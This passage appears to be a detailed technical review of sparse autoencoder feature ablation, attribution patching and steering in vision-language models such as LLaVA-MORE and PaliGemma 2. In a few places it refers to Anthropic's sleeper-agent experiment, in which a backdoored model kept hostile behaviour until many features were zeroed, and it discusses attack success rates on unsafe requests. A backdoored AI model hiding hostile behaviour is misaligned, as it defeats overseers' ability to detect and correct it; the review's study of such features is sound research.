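The safety results are the only ones that include the average over all candidates. Removing each of the 1,061 candidate features in turn lowered the attack success rate by 9.67 points on average, compared with 24 points for the top feature in each of the six safety categories. The abstract gives only the larger figure, but the smaller one better reflects the effect of removing a typical candidate. That effect is still substantial, since each removal takes out a single direction and general accuracy fell by only 0.03 points on average.

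A lower attack success rate doesn't always mean that the model refuses more often. Nonsense output also lowers the rate, because the judge counts only answers that comply with the unsafe action. Batra and colleagues acknowledge that, for a minority of the safety features, removal makes the output collapse instead of producing a refusal. They currently need a separate filter to exclude these cases. They don't say how large the minority is, or whether the average of 9.67 points includes it.

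The two controls are poor at detecting collapse. A model may still manage a one-word answer to a yes/no question when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. The MSSBench control counts unsafe answers to harmless requests, so a model that produced nonsense or refused every request would also pass. It would be more informative to have the judge sort responses to both unsafe and harmless requests into refusals, safe and useful answers, unsafe answers and incoherent text. The safety tests also need their own random-feature control, because the published one covers only spatial and general questions.

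### One set of figures, two descriptions

The February and August papers print the same results for LLaVA-MORE but describe the experiment differently:

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the group removes the direction | The residual stream at layer L, the feature's own layer | Three points in every layer |
| What the control column contains | The effect of removing random features from the same layer | The effect of removing the same feature on non-spatial relations |
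| Features listed | 11 | 10, without the weakest |

For the ten features that appear in both papers, all 30 figures for spatial accuracy, general accuracy and the control are identical to two decimal places. Two different interventions would almost never produce identical figures. Either the February experiment covered every layer and the February paper described it incompletely, or the August paper reprints results from removal at one layer. The August paper states that these features went through the three-point procedure in all layers, which makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

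The LLaVA-MORE control column in the August paper probably contains the old random-feature control under a new heading. Each value corresponds to a whole number of answers from the feature's own test subset. For example, −0.88 for "above" is 3 out of 341, and −2.71 for "right side of" is 13 out of 480. This fits the February definition, in which the group tests random features on the same subset. Under the August definition, every feature would share one set of non-spatial statements. The PaliGemma 2 values fit that definition, since they are all multiples of about 0.22, or one answer in roughly 455. If the LLaVA-MORE column is the old control, the paper has no evidence that removing these features spares non-spatial relations in that model, although the results on general questions still suggest that the effects are specific.

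The February paper also has smaller internal differences, with the appendix giving a different drop in spatial accuracy for three of the six features in the main table. The largest difference is for "left of", where the drop is 9.05 points in one place and 10.24 in the other. None of this reverses a conclusion, but the group would need to confirm which procedure produced the LLaVA-MORE figures before anyone compares them with those for the other two models.

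### Redundancy and cancellation

A small effect from removing one feature doesn't show that the feature is unimportant, because others may carry the same information. The sleeper agent in Anthropic's experiment, for example, kept its hostile behaviour until the researchers held at least ten features at zero. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing any one of eight selected features, even across the whole image, never changed the predicted class.

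One way to measure redundancy is to divide the effect of removing two features together by the sum of their separate effects. If removing either feature lowers a score by 8 points and removing both lowers it by 9, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56. A ratio of 1 means the features act independently. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports a median redundancy ratio of 0.74 for 20 pairs of related features in a model of cell biology. For every pair, the joint effect was smaller than the sum, and redundancy increased when the researchers removed three features at once.

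In other cases, removing features has a visible effect only when many are removed together. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) zeroed the features that mattered most to a classifier of human actions. With a standard SAE, removing the top 50 lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features made almost no difference. With another SAE design, removing the top 500 lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%.

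In the Oxford results, three LLaVA-MORE features have the label "above / on top" and the same number of test examples, 846. Removing them one at a time lowered the score by 7.9, 7.7 and 6.4 points. Removing all three would lower it by about 22 points if each contributes something different, but by only about 8 if they are largely copies of one another. Neither paper reports removing several features together, so it isn't known how much of the model's spatial ability depends on the features identified.

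When researchers project out several directions one at a time, a later projection can bring back part of a direction they already removed, unless the directions are perpendicular. For example, projecting (1, 0) out of (4, 4) leaves (0, 4), but then projecting out (0.6, 0.8) gives (−1.92, 1.44), which has a component along (1, 0) again. To avoid this, researchers need to remove the whole subspace at once by computing y − QQᵀy, where y is the original vector and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. In this example, the two directions span the whole plane, so nothing would remain.

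Removing one feature can also do more damage than you would expect from what the feature represents. For example, two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 5, add up to (8, 0) because their second coordinates cancel. Setting the first feature to zero leaves (4, −3), so the later layers receive a second coordinate of −3 instead of the 0 that the model produced.

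Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found signs of this in real SAEs. In the middle layers of the language models they studied, 70–99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, and a TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features. Removing only the parts of the most important features that lie outside this direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models, which fits the idea that the damage comes from broken cancellation. In five of their ten models, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed.

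The problem was much milder in the backbones the Oxford group used. In Gemma-2-2B, 87% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 56% did, which is still below the rate for the whole dictionary. Broken cancellation would also probably harm answers to general questions, but the reported features don't. Broken cancellation may help explain why the features the group selected without the rotation test did so much general damage. It would be easy to check how closely each selected direction aligns with the dominant one.

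### How attribution patching works

Removing a feature tests what it does to later layers. To find out what activates it, the Oxford group looks at earlier layers, especially their attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads, which work independently. L13H1 means head 1 in layer 13.

Activation patching directly tests which attention heads activate a feature. Researchers run the model on two inputs, replace one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measure how the feature's activation changes. This takes a separate run for every head and every example. A feature at layer 15 of LLaVA-MORE has about 500 heads before it, so testing them all on 100 examples would take about 50,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass per example.

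The estimate needs a single number to explain. For a feature with direction v in layer L, Batra and colleagues use the sum of the residual stream's components along v over the text positions after the image:

S = Σ_t (y_t · v)

They chose S over the feature's activation because a TopK or JumpReLU feature has no useful gradient when it is off. As with projection, S includes whatever else lies along v. On the input (3, 4) in the small example, S would be 3 for feature 1, although its activation is 0. A head can therefore score highly by changing the component along v without switching the feature on.

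The first run, called clean, uses the original image and question. The second, called corrupt, replaces every image token at the backbone's input with the same average vector, computed from 256 other VQAv2 examples. This keeps the vectors within a typical range but removes everything specific to the picture, including what the objects are and where they are. A head that only recognises a cat could therefore score highly for a feature about position.

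If z is a head's output at one position, the group computes two scores:

A = |(z_corrupt − z_clean) · ∇S(clean)|

B = |(z_clean − z_corrupt) · ∇S(corrupt)|

Here ∇S is the gradient of S with respect to z. Score A estimates how much S would change if the head lost its information about the picture, and score B how much it would change if the head regained it. The group takes the absolute value of each score, then averages over the text positions and over the 100 examples that activate the feature most strongly. A head that adds 2 to S at one position and subtracts 2 at another therefore scores 2, though its total effect is zero. The scores also don't show whether a head strengthens or suppresses a feature.

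### The heads it found

The top heads for three LLaVA-MORE features were:

| Feature | Top heads by score A | Top heads by score B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, "in front of" | L13H1, L12H12, L13H18 | L13H18, L5H17, L13H1 |
| Layer 20, "at the back of" | L12H12, L13H18, L13H1 | L13H1, L13H18, L14H31 |
| Layer 7, "above" | L5H17, L6H5, L0H31 | L5H17, L2H5, L2H6 |

L13H1 and L13H18 appear under both scores for the first two features, which suggests that related spatial features share some of their inputs. These heads can't influence the third feature, because it is in layer 7. The two scores agree on only one top head for that feature, L5H17, which also appears once for "in front of". The group concludes that a small number of mid-layer heads drive the spatial features. That is plausible for the later features, but the layer 7 feature depends on other heads. Only heads before a feature can receive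 a score, so scores for mid-layer features will tend to peak in the early or middle layers anyway.

The group also found that, for questions about "on top of", L13H1 attended to the relevant parts of the picture and the lowest-scoring heads did not. These are chosen examples, however, and Naghashyar and colleagues observe that the same heads also pick out salient objects and attributes under other prompts. The heads that the spatial features rely on may therefore be general-purpose ones that find whatever the question mentions. The two papers also describe the method differently. The February paper describes taking gradients with respect to the heads' queries and keys, while the formulas in the August paper use the heads' outputs, but both papers list the same heads.

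### Why the heads need direct patching

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can misestimate the effect of replacing the whole picture, which is a large change. Suppose that S depends on a head's output z through z², with z = 3 in the clean run and z = 1 in the corrupt run. The true change in S is 8. Score A multiplies the slope at z = 3, which is 6, by the change in z, which is 2, and gives 12. Score B uses the slope at z = 1, which is 2, and gives 4. Agreement between the scores is some reassurance, but both would miss the effect if the curve were flat at both ends and steep in between.

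Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of such errors. If δ is the change in the component's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the error is

½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

For z², this gives ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, which is exactly the difference between 12 and 8. Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with direct patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, it was about 20% for two tasks and 53% for recalling facts. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by direct patching but 27th by attribution patching. The Oxford estimates may be more accurate, because they predict the effect on a feature only a few layers later instead of on the model's final answer, but nobody has checked this.

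Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the doubtful estimates. They divide the second-order term by the original estimate and flag a component if the ratio is large. In a test on GPT-2, correcting the flagged components gave 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the compute. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use some direct patching. They found that a few components account for most of the error and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts. On a fact-recall task, corrections learned from a few exact measurements cut the error in the average effects by 75–79%.

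The Oxford group reports no direct patching, but a shortlist of heads makes it practical. Testing 20 heads on 100 examples would take about 2,000 runs for each feature, plus the clean and corrupt runs. The group could replace L13H1's output with its value from the corrupt run, measure both S and the feature's activation directly, and check whether the model's answer to the spatial question changes. It should include some low-scoring heads, since attribution patching can underestimate an important one. It should also patch L13H1 and L13H18 together, because if both supply the same information, patching either alone may change little.

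## Steering with a feature

Steering tests whether a feature can cause a behaviour. Researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model runs, or strengthen the feature where it is already active, and check whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. To test whether the behaviour depends on the feature, they remove the feature instead.

### Adding, clamping and scaling

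Let x be an activation vector, h_f(x) the feature's activation and v its decoder direction, with length 1. The simplest operation adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

x + αv

Clamping sets the feature's contribution to a chosen value c:

x + (c − h_f(x)) v

Scaling multiplies the contribution by a factor s:

x + (s − 1) h_f(x) v

Feature 1 in the small two-dimensional SAE has the direction (1, 0), with an activation of 1 on the input (4, 4) and 0 on (3, 4). With α, c and s all set to 2, the results are:

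| Input | Adding | Clamping | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (6, 4) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| (3, 4) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (3, 4) |

Scaling has no effect on (3, 4), because the feature's activation there is zero and multiplying it still gives zero. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out this limit in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and a written instruction. Scaling can show what happens when the model does more of something it is already doing. To test whether a feature can produce a behaviour that was absent, researchers have to add or clamp.

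Removing a feature is a special case of clamping or scaling it. Clamping it to zero or scaling it by zero is zero-ablation, and clamping it to its average activation is mean-ablation.

Adding is the only one of the three that doesn't need the SAE's encoder, so it works with any direction, even one that didn't come from an SAE. But it pushes every input equally, whether or not the push is appropriate. *Dr. No* reduces this problem when steering the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6 towards declining questions that it has too little evidence to answer. It adds the directions of three features linked to declining and subtracts those of three linked to answering. It then multiplies the whole vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the declining features are already active, so answerable questions should get only a small push.

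The same scaling factor can affect two models very differently. When Grant and colleagues scaled features by −3, the success rate of the robot model π0.5 fell by 84 percentage points, but that of OpenVLA-OFT fell by only 6. A steering strength is therefore hard to interpret without a measurement of its effect on the model being steered.

### What steering can show

Steering can support a feature's label more directly than removal can. If removing a "left of" feature lowers accuracy, the model may have lost the relation itself, the ability to understand the question or something more general. If adding the feature makes the model describe objects as on the left, the label is much more convincing. Steering can also find features that are sufficient for a behaviour but not necessary. In Anthropic's sleeper agent, one feature could start the hostile behaviour without the trigger, but holding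 that feature at zero did not stop the behaviour.

However, adding a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. Suppose a later layer computes a score by adding the two coordinates of a vector, but the second coordinate is zero on every normal input. Adding 5 to either coordinate raises the score by 5, so steering makes them look equally important, but removing the second coordinate changes nothing on normal inputs because it is already zero. Adding a large multiple of a direction can also produce vectors unlike any that the later layers received in training, and their response is then weak evidence of how the model normally works. To show that the model ordinarily uses a direction, researchers have to remove it on normal inputs and check whether the behaviour changes.

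Gains in accuracy from steering are also hard to interpret. Additive steering adds the same vector for every question, so the vector can't carry information about a particular picture, such as whether the cat is to the left of the dog. Accuracy can rise because the model makes better use of the information it already has about the picture, or because the vector favours whichever answer is more often correct.

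A hypothetical test has 60 true and 40 false statements about pictures. Before steering, the model answers "true" to 30 of the true statements and 12 of the false ones, so it gets 30 + 28 = 58 right. Steering makes it answer "true" 25 percentage points more often for both kinds of statement. It then answers "true" to 45 of the true statements and 22 of the false ones, so it gets 45 + 18 = 63 right. Accuracy has risen by 5 points, but the model is no better at telling true statements from false ones.

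*Dr. No* includes a baseline that would reveal this, called logit bias, which adds a fixed number to the model's score for one answer without changing the internal activations. If adding a number to the score for "true" raises accuracy as much as steering does, the steering result is not evidence of better spatial reasoning.

### Contrastive activation addition

The standard alternative to steering with a feature is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues described in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024). It needs no SAE. Researchers run the model on positive and negative examples of a behaviour, average the activations at one layer over each set, and take the difference:

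d = E[x | positive] − E[x | negative]

They then add αd at that layer, usually in the middle of the model. Other papers call d the difference in means.

An SAE can describe what d contains. Each activation vector is the sum of its features' contributions, a constant offset and the SAE's error e. The offset cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, which leaves

d = Σ_f (h̄_f,pos − h̄_f,neg) v_f + (ē_pos − ē_neg)

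The bars stand for averages. CAA is therefore equivalent to steering with every feature, each weighted by how much more active it is on the positive examples, plus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Steering with a few selected features drops the rest of the sum. This should help if the dropped terms reflect accidental differences between the two sets of examples, such as wording or length, but it will hurt if the behaviour depends on many features or on something the SAE missed.

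Batra and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called MMDiff-CAA. They calculate a difference in means at each of several layers, give each one a length of 1, and add α times that direction at its layer. At the layer of the chosen feature, they also add the feature's decoder direction:

x + αd + γ_f v_f

Here γ_f is 1, 3 or 10. For spatial reasoning, the edit applies to all text positions, and the positive and negative examples are VSR captions. The directions come from the instruction-tuned version of PaliGemma 2, but the group adds them to the base version.

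The group turned the text-reading task into multiple choice, with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and steered only at the position where the model chooses. The examples were correct answers and distorted versions of them. This setup is easy to score, but if the wrong options are distorted in similar ways, steering could simply make the model prefer text that looks well formed. Repeating the test with a blank image would show whether the gain depends on reading.

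### Where MMDiff's gain comes from

The group tested each part of the method separately on the ten main spatial features. The average changes in VSR accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| What the group added | Change |
|---|---|
| One feature's direction | +2.63 |
| All ten features' directions | +3.66 |
| CAA at one layer | +8.96 |
| CAA at several layers | +10.78 |
| CAA at several layers and one feature's direction | +12.59 |

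Without any SAE direction, CAA achieves 71% of the full improvement when applied at one layer and 86% when applied at several. Adding the feature's direction to CAA at several layers provides the remaining 1.81 points. Used alone, the direction adds 2.63 points, and using all ten directions together adds only about one point more than using one.

The abstract gives a 3.6-point advantage over single-layer CAA, but half of this comes from steering at more layers. Batra and colleagues count that half as a benefit of their method too, because they steer at the layers where they found the features. But the ten features come from eight layers between layers 4 and 15 of a 26-layer model. Someone without an SAE might well have chosen a similar range, since CAA normally uses middle layers. The paper doesn't compare these layers with others.

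Steering at more layers, or adding a feature's direction on top of CAA, also increases the total steering strength unless the group reduced α to compensate. To show that the choice of layers or the feature matters, the group would need to compare against single-layer CAA at the same total strength.

The average also depends heavily on one feature, "ahead of", for which the combined method beat single-layer CAA by 15.4 points. Its average advantage on the other nine features was about 2.3 points. The test for "ahead of" may have been very small. Removing that feature lowered accuracy by 10.26 points, which matches 4 answers out of 39, and 15.4 points would be 6 out of 39.

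The text-reading results are similar. Across five features, single-layer CAA raised accuracy by an average of 2.21 points and the combined method by 4.02. Most of the difference comes from one feature for text in photographed scenes, which gained 2.88 points under CAA and 10.58 under the combined method. For the other four features, the combined method was better by only 0.3 points on average, and for one it was slightly worse. Batra and colleagues observe that the method helps most where the feature's direction already steers well on its own.

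### How the strengths were chosen

The paper gives no value for α. It also doesn't explain how the group chose α or picked among the three values of γ_f, or which data it used. This matters because the feature's direction adds so little. If the group tried all three values of γ_f on the test statements and kept the best one for each feature, some of the 1.81 points would be luck.

The same problem arises when researchers report only the features whose removal does the most damage. If adding a direction changed 8 answers out of 200, each as likely to become right as wrong, the best of three independent attempts would still gain about 1.2 percentage points on average. Three strengths of the same direction would not be fully independent, so picking the best of them would probably produce a smaller gain, but multi-layer CAA alone would not get this advantage.

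VSR supplies both the test statements and the captions used for the CAA directions. The paper doesn't say whether the group kept the two sets separate.

Other studies show how to avoid both problems. *Dr. No* finds its features on one dataset, fixes the layer, the strength and the number of features before testing, and evaluates on other datasets. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, divide their data into three parts, one for finding features, one for choosing strengths and one for the final test. Splitting VSR by image, as suggested for the removal tests, would also work here.

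### SAE steering against simpler directions

Using their AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features steered Gemma 2 models less well than simple baselines, and that prompting worked best. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reply that a feature that responds to a concept in the input often has little influence on the output, and that choosing features by their effect on the output closes much of the gap.

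If they are right, MMDiff's selection isn't ideal for steering, because it first filters features by how often they fire. Ranking the remaining features by the effect of removing them partly makes up for this, but amplifying a feature may not improve anything, even if removing it does damage.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares SAEs with simpler directions in AION-1, a model trained on data from astronomical surveys. The model's inputs include a telescope image and a map of where the survey's software detected objects. Moving the map by 25 pixels makes the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness collapse, even though the image is unchanged. Kendiukhov tried to repair the estimate by adding a vector to the model's activations at one layer. Recovery is 0% if the estimate isn't repaired at all and 100% if it matches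 the one the model gives with the correct map.

Kendiukhov trained 15 SAEs with different sizes, sparsity levels and seeds. For each, the steering vector combined the features that were most selective for the correct map. One baseline was the difference in means between activations with the correct and the displaced map. Another used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. All vectors had the same length:

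| Steering vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| SAE features, 15 dictionaries | 26.0–74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| PCA | 68.1–73.4% |

Every dictionary beat the random direction, so the features carried information about the map. But only two beat the difference in means, and only one beat PCA.

The results also varied widely by seed. Three dictionaries with 2,048 features and the same sparsity recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. This 18.4-point spread is larger than the gap between the median dictionary and the difference in means, so someone who trained only one dictionary could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about SAEs. Reconstruction quality did not predict steering performance either. The dictionary with the lowest FVU, 0.023, recovered 53.5%, while the best one for steering had an FVU of 0.067 and only about a tenth of its features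 ever fired.

This is a hard test for SAEs for two reasons. The difference in means is the average damage that the displaced map causes, so adding it back is close to the ideal repair. The SAEs were also trained on only 576,000 activation vectors. Ghosh and colleagues found that very few BatchTopK features recur even with 5 million vectors, and Kendiukhov used BatchTopK SAEs, so more data might reduce the spread between seeds. MMDiff's warm-started dictionaries should vary less, but nobody has measured how well they would steer if they started from a different published dictionary.

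Grant and colleagues found a smaller difference in π0.5, whose vision-language part is PaliGemma, the predecessor of PaliGemma 2. They replaced the robot's instruction with meaningless filler and tried to restore the intended goal by adding a single direction to the activations at the instruction's position. At layer 5, the robot did the right task in 74 of 150 episodes when the direction was an ordinary difference in means, and in 64 when it was built from the top 32 SAE features. This gap could be due to chance, so the 32 features apparently held most of the useful signal, but they did not improve on the simpler direction.

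### Matching interventions by their effect

Kendiukhov gave all the steering vectors the same length, which is fairer than letting each method use its own scale. But later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two vectors of equal length can change the output by very different amounts. Kaneko and colleagues instead match interventions by their effect on the output. For each method, they adjust the strength until steering changes the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount. They measure this change with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q:

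D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p / q)

This measure is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers then compare how much each method changed the target behaviour. A method will do well if, for example, it makes text more positive with little other disruption to the model.

Their method replaces the model's activations with a sparse copy at every layer. To keep reconstruction error out of the comparison, they measure each method's gains relative to its own result at a steering strength of zero.

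They used this comparison to test a new kind of sparse dictionary, which learns features that predict the features of the next layer. Across eight language models and two tasks, sentiment and truthfulness, it steered best in 15 of 16 cases, averaged over five seeds, and was significantly better than every alternative in 12. On the smallest GPT-2 model, it shifted sentiment by 0.167 at the matched output change, compared with 0.124 for an ordinary SAE. How a dictionary learns its features evidently affects how well they steer. But the main comparison covers only sparse methods, so it doesn't show whether SAEs can match CAA.

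Matching the KL divergence also has limits. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can change the output by the same amount but differ in how specific the change is. For example, one might alter only the sentiment while the other also changes the topic.

### Controls for a steering claim

The most basic control is a random direction of the same length. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues restored the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes with a single direction at layer 2. A random direction restored it in only 6 episodes, and a direction calculated for a different task did so in only 2, so the effect clearly depended on the particular direction used.

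Comparison with random directions is especially important at high strengths. In a separate test with its own strength scale, Kendiukhov's difference in means recovered 46% of the lost brightness at a strength of 4, compared with 5% for a random vector. At a strength of 8 it recovered 89%, but the random vector recovered 66%, so most of the apparent recovery no longer depended on the direction. For this reason, Kendiukhov fixed the strength in advance and judged the methods at 4.

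MMDiff includes random features in its removal tests but not in its steering tests. A steering control could keep multi-layer CAA as it is and replace the feature's direction with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and with the same choice of γ_f. If accuracy still rose by nearly 1.8 points, the feature would not be responsible for the gain. Directions from other adapted features would be a stricter control because they are more typical of the vectors the model normally processes.

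A dose-response curve, which plots the effect against the steering strength, is more informative than one selected result. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct to ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or about alternatives, without mentioning the type in the prompt. Another language model classified each question by type and rated its fluency and form from 0 to 5. As the strength rose, more of the questions were of the intended type, but eventually their quality fell. Quality began to fall at lower strengths for questions about causes and about evidence than for the other types.

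Morise counts a result only if its quality score passes a cutoff that depends on the model. Without a cutoff, the best-scoring strength may be one at which the model repeats a few words associated with the target. But Morise reports the best score over several strengths and settings, all measured on the same 200 topics, which favours methods with more settings to try. Choosing the strength on separate topics would remove that advantage. The curve should also extend to negative strengths, where a correctly labelled feature should make the behaviour rarer.

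As in the removal tests, the short answers in MMDiff's spatial and text-reading tests can hide a collapse in fluency. Asking the steered model to describe some of the test images would reveal one.

Tests on unrelated tasks matter even more here, because the directions come from an instruction-tuned model and are added to one that isn't. They may partly transfer a general ability to answer questions in the expected form, which would also raise accuracy on questions about colour or number. The gain on VSR would then not be specific to spatial reasoning. The group tested general accuracy and non-spatial relations after removing features, so it could run the same tests after steering.

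Finally, the whole procedure needs to be repeated with several seeds, from training the dictionary to selecting the features and choosing the strengths. Repeating only the steering run would miss the kind of variation that Kendiukhov found between dictionaries. MMDiff's seed check shows that the ten main directions are stable across retraining from the same starting dictionary, but it doesn't include steering. A simple next step would be to steer with the directions from both runs and check whether they add the same number of points.

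## Testing the same feature in the old and the new model

To find out what training changed, researchers have to intervene on the same direction in both versions of the model and compare the effects. Suppose that removing a direction from a vision-language model makes it worse at judging whether a cat is under a table. The model evidently uses the direction, but its language backbone may have already used it for the word "under" before multimodal training.

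### A difference of differences

Let A_old and A_new be the accuracy of the two versions on the same questions, and let A(−v) be a version's accuracy after researchers remove direction v. The effect of the removal in each version is

E_old(v) = A_old(−v) − A_old

E_new(v) = A_new(−v) − A_new

and the change that training made to this effect is

D(v) = E_new(v) − E_old(v)

Each version is compared with its own baseline because the new model is usually better overall and that improvement should not count as an effect of the feature.

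For example, removing the "close to" feature from PaliGemma 2 lowers accuracy by 7.53 points before instruction tuning and by 18.28 points after it. D is therefore −18.28 − (−7.53) = −10.75 points. The feature became more important, but about 41% of its final effect was present before tuning.

The same subtraction works for steering, where researchers add the direction instead of removing it. Removing the direction shows whether the old model uses it on these questions, while adding it shows whether the old model's later layers would respond if it were present. In both cases, researchers should also calculate D for random directions, because one version may be easier to disrupt in general.

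### PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning

Batra and colleagues carried out the removal test on their ten main spatial features. They used two published checkpoints of PaliGemma 2, called pt-448 (before instruction tuning) and mix-448 (after it), and projected each direction out of every layer at the text positions. The changes in accuracy on VSR, in percentage points, were:

| Feature | Before tuning | After tuning | Difference |
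|---|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.08 | −30.62 | −28.54 |
| Close to | −7.53 | −18.28 | −10.75 |
| Touching | −4.84 | −12.10 | −7.26 |
| Consists of | −2.86 | −11.43 | −8.57 |
| Ahead of | −10.26 | −10.26 | 0.00 |
| Left of | −4.64 | −9.60 | −4.96 |
| In / inside / on | −2.09 | −8.63 | −6.54 |
| Behind | +1.55 | −8.04 | −9.59 |
| Across | −2.08 | −7.58 | −5.50 |
| Facing | +3.27 | −6.86 | −10.13 |
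| Average | −3.16 | −12.34 | −9.18 |

The paper calls this roughly a threefold increase. The ratio of the two averages is closer to four, but three is about right for a typical feature among the eight that lowered accuracy in both versions. The "right side of" feature accounts for almost a third of the total change. Without it, the average goes from −3.3 to −10.3 points. The feature's result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the percentages correspond to 10 lost answers out of 480 before tuning and 147 after.

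Two features, "behind" and "facing", change sign. Batra and colleagues interpret them as noise before instruction tuning and conclude that multimodal training introduced these spatial behaviours. For "facing", the percentages correspond to a gain of 10 answers out of 306 before tuning and a loss of 21 after. A gain of 10 could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that pt-448 did not depend on the direction for these questions than that the direction harmed the model.

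The "ahead of" feature is the clearest example in this comparison of a causal feature that is not new. Removing it lowers mix-448's accuracy more than removing five of the other nine does, but it lowers pt-448's accuracy by exactly the same amount. The drop is probably only four answers in each version, though, and they may not be the same four.

### What the earlier checkpoint had already learned

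The earlier checkpoint in this comparison is a vision-language model rather than a text-only model. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google trained it. In stage 0, Google trained the image encoder and the Gemma 2 language model separately. In stage 1, it joined them and trained all their parameters together on a billion examples. Stage 2 added 50 million examples with larger images, 448 pixels on a side, and then 10 million at 896 pixels. Stage 3 fine-tunes the model for particular tasks.

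The pt-448 checkpoint was trained on the billion examples of stage 1 and then on the 448-pixel part of stage 2. According to Google's model card, *paligemma2-3b-mix-448*, the mix checkpoint was further fine-tuned on a mixture of academic tasks. The removal test therefore covers only this fine-tuning.

Much of the earlier training also concerned where things are. The data included captions, text reading, questions about images, and object detection, in which the model has to write the coordinates of the objects it finds. So pt-448 very likely learned something about spatial relations.

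Batra and colleagues correctly say that pt-448 has a vision encoder and lacks only the instruction tuning. But they conclude that the spatial features mostly come from multimodal fine-tuning and that the model did not inherit them from the base language model, Gemma 2 2B. Their experiment can't support the claim about inheritance because they never tested Gemma 2 2B. The effect that "close to" already had in pt-448 could come from text pretraining or from the billion image examples.

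Testing the step from text to images is harder because Gemma 2 2B cannot take images as input. One option is to give both models text-only spatial questions, such as "The cup is left of the plate. Is the plate right of the cup?", and remove the direction from each model. If Gemma's answers get worse too, it already used the direction for spatial language. Another option is to repeat the image test on a frozen Gemma with a trained adapter, like the one described earlier.

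### Why the earlier effects may look too small

All ten directions come from SAEs trained on mix-448, and they may fit pt-448 less well. Suppose that the earlier model represents the same concept along a slightly different direction u, whose cosine with v is c. If a later layer reads the concept along u, projecting out v leaves this share of the signal:

u · (u − (u · v) v) = 1 − c²

The projection removes 64% of what the later layer reads when the cosine is 0.8, but only 36% when it is 0.6. Removal would then do less damage in pt-448 even if the concept were equally important there.

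To check this, the group could retrain the Gemma Scope dictionaries first on pt-448 and then on mix-448. Each feature would then have one direction per checkpoint, and the group could remove both directions from both models. If removing each direction from its own model did equal damage, instruction tuning would have rotated the feature without making it more important. The extra dictionary would also show at which stage the feature rotated.

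The group chose the ten features for the damage their removal did in mix-448, which also biases the comparison against the earlier checkpoint, pt-448. If chance inflated the mix-448 results, the effects in pt-448 would look smaller by comparison even if tuning had changed nothing. To check this, the group could repeat the test with the ten features that matter most in pt-448. If the effects of those features also grew after tuning, selection would not explain the increase.

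The third problem is that the two versions may differ in accuracy before any feature is removed. Google intends the pt checkpoints for further fine-tuning, so pt-448 may be poor at answering VSR's true/false questions. A model that scores close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, has little accuracy to lose. Suppose the old model scores 56% and the new one 86%, and removing a feature halves each model's margin above 50%. The old model falls by 3 points and the new one by 18, so D is −15 even though the feature is equally important to both in relative terms.

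The published comparison lists the changes in accuracy but not the starting accuracies. In the steering tests, the combined method raised the base version's accuracy on "ahead of" by 30.77 points, so that version must have started at about 69% or lower on this relation. Reporting the starting accuracies would show how serious the problem is. It would also help to measure the difference between the log-probabilities of "true" and "false", which can change even when the answer does not.

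### How much of the prediction gap the features close

Instead of testing features one at a time, researchers can ask how much of the difference between two models a whole set of features explains. Minder and colleagues did this for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They ran both models on the same conversations and took the base model's activation vector at the middle layer. They then added the chat model's contributions from a set S of crosscoder features:

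x_S = x_old + Σ_{f in S} h_f d_f,new

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token predictions differed from the chat model's own. The divergence with no features added is the gap that adding features is meant to close.

When all the features are used, the vector is the chat model's reconstruction plus the base model's reconstruction error. On 512 conversations, this closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over tokens 2 to 10 of each response. The gap was also more than three times as large on those early tokens, which determine how the model responds.

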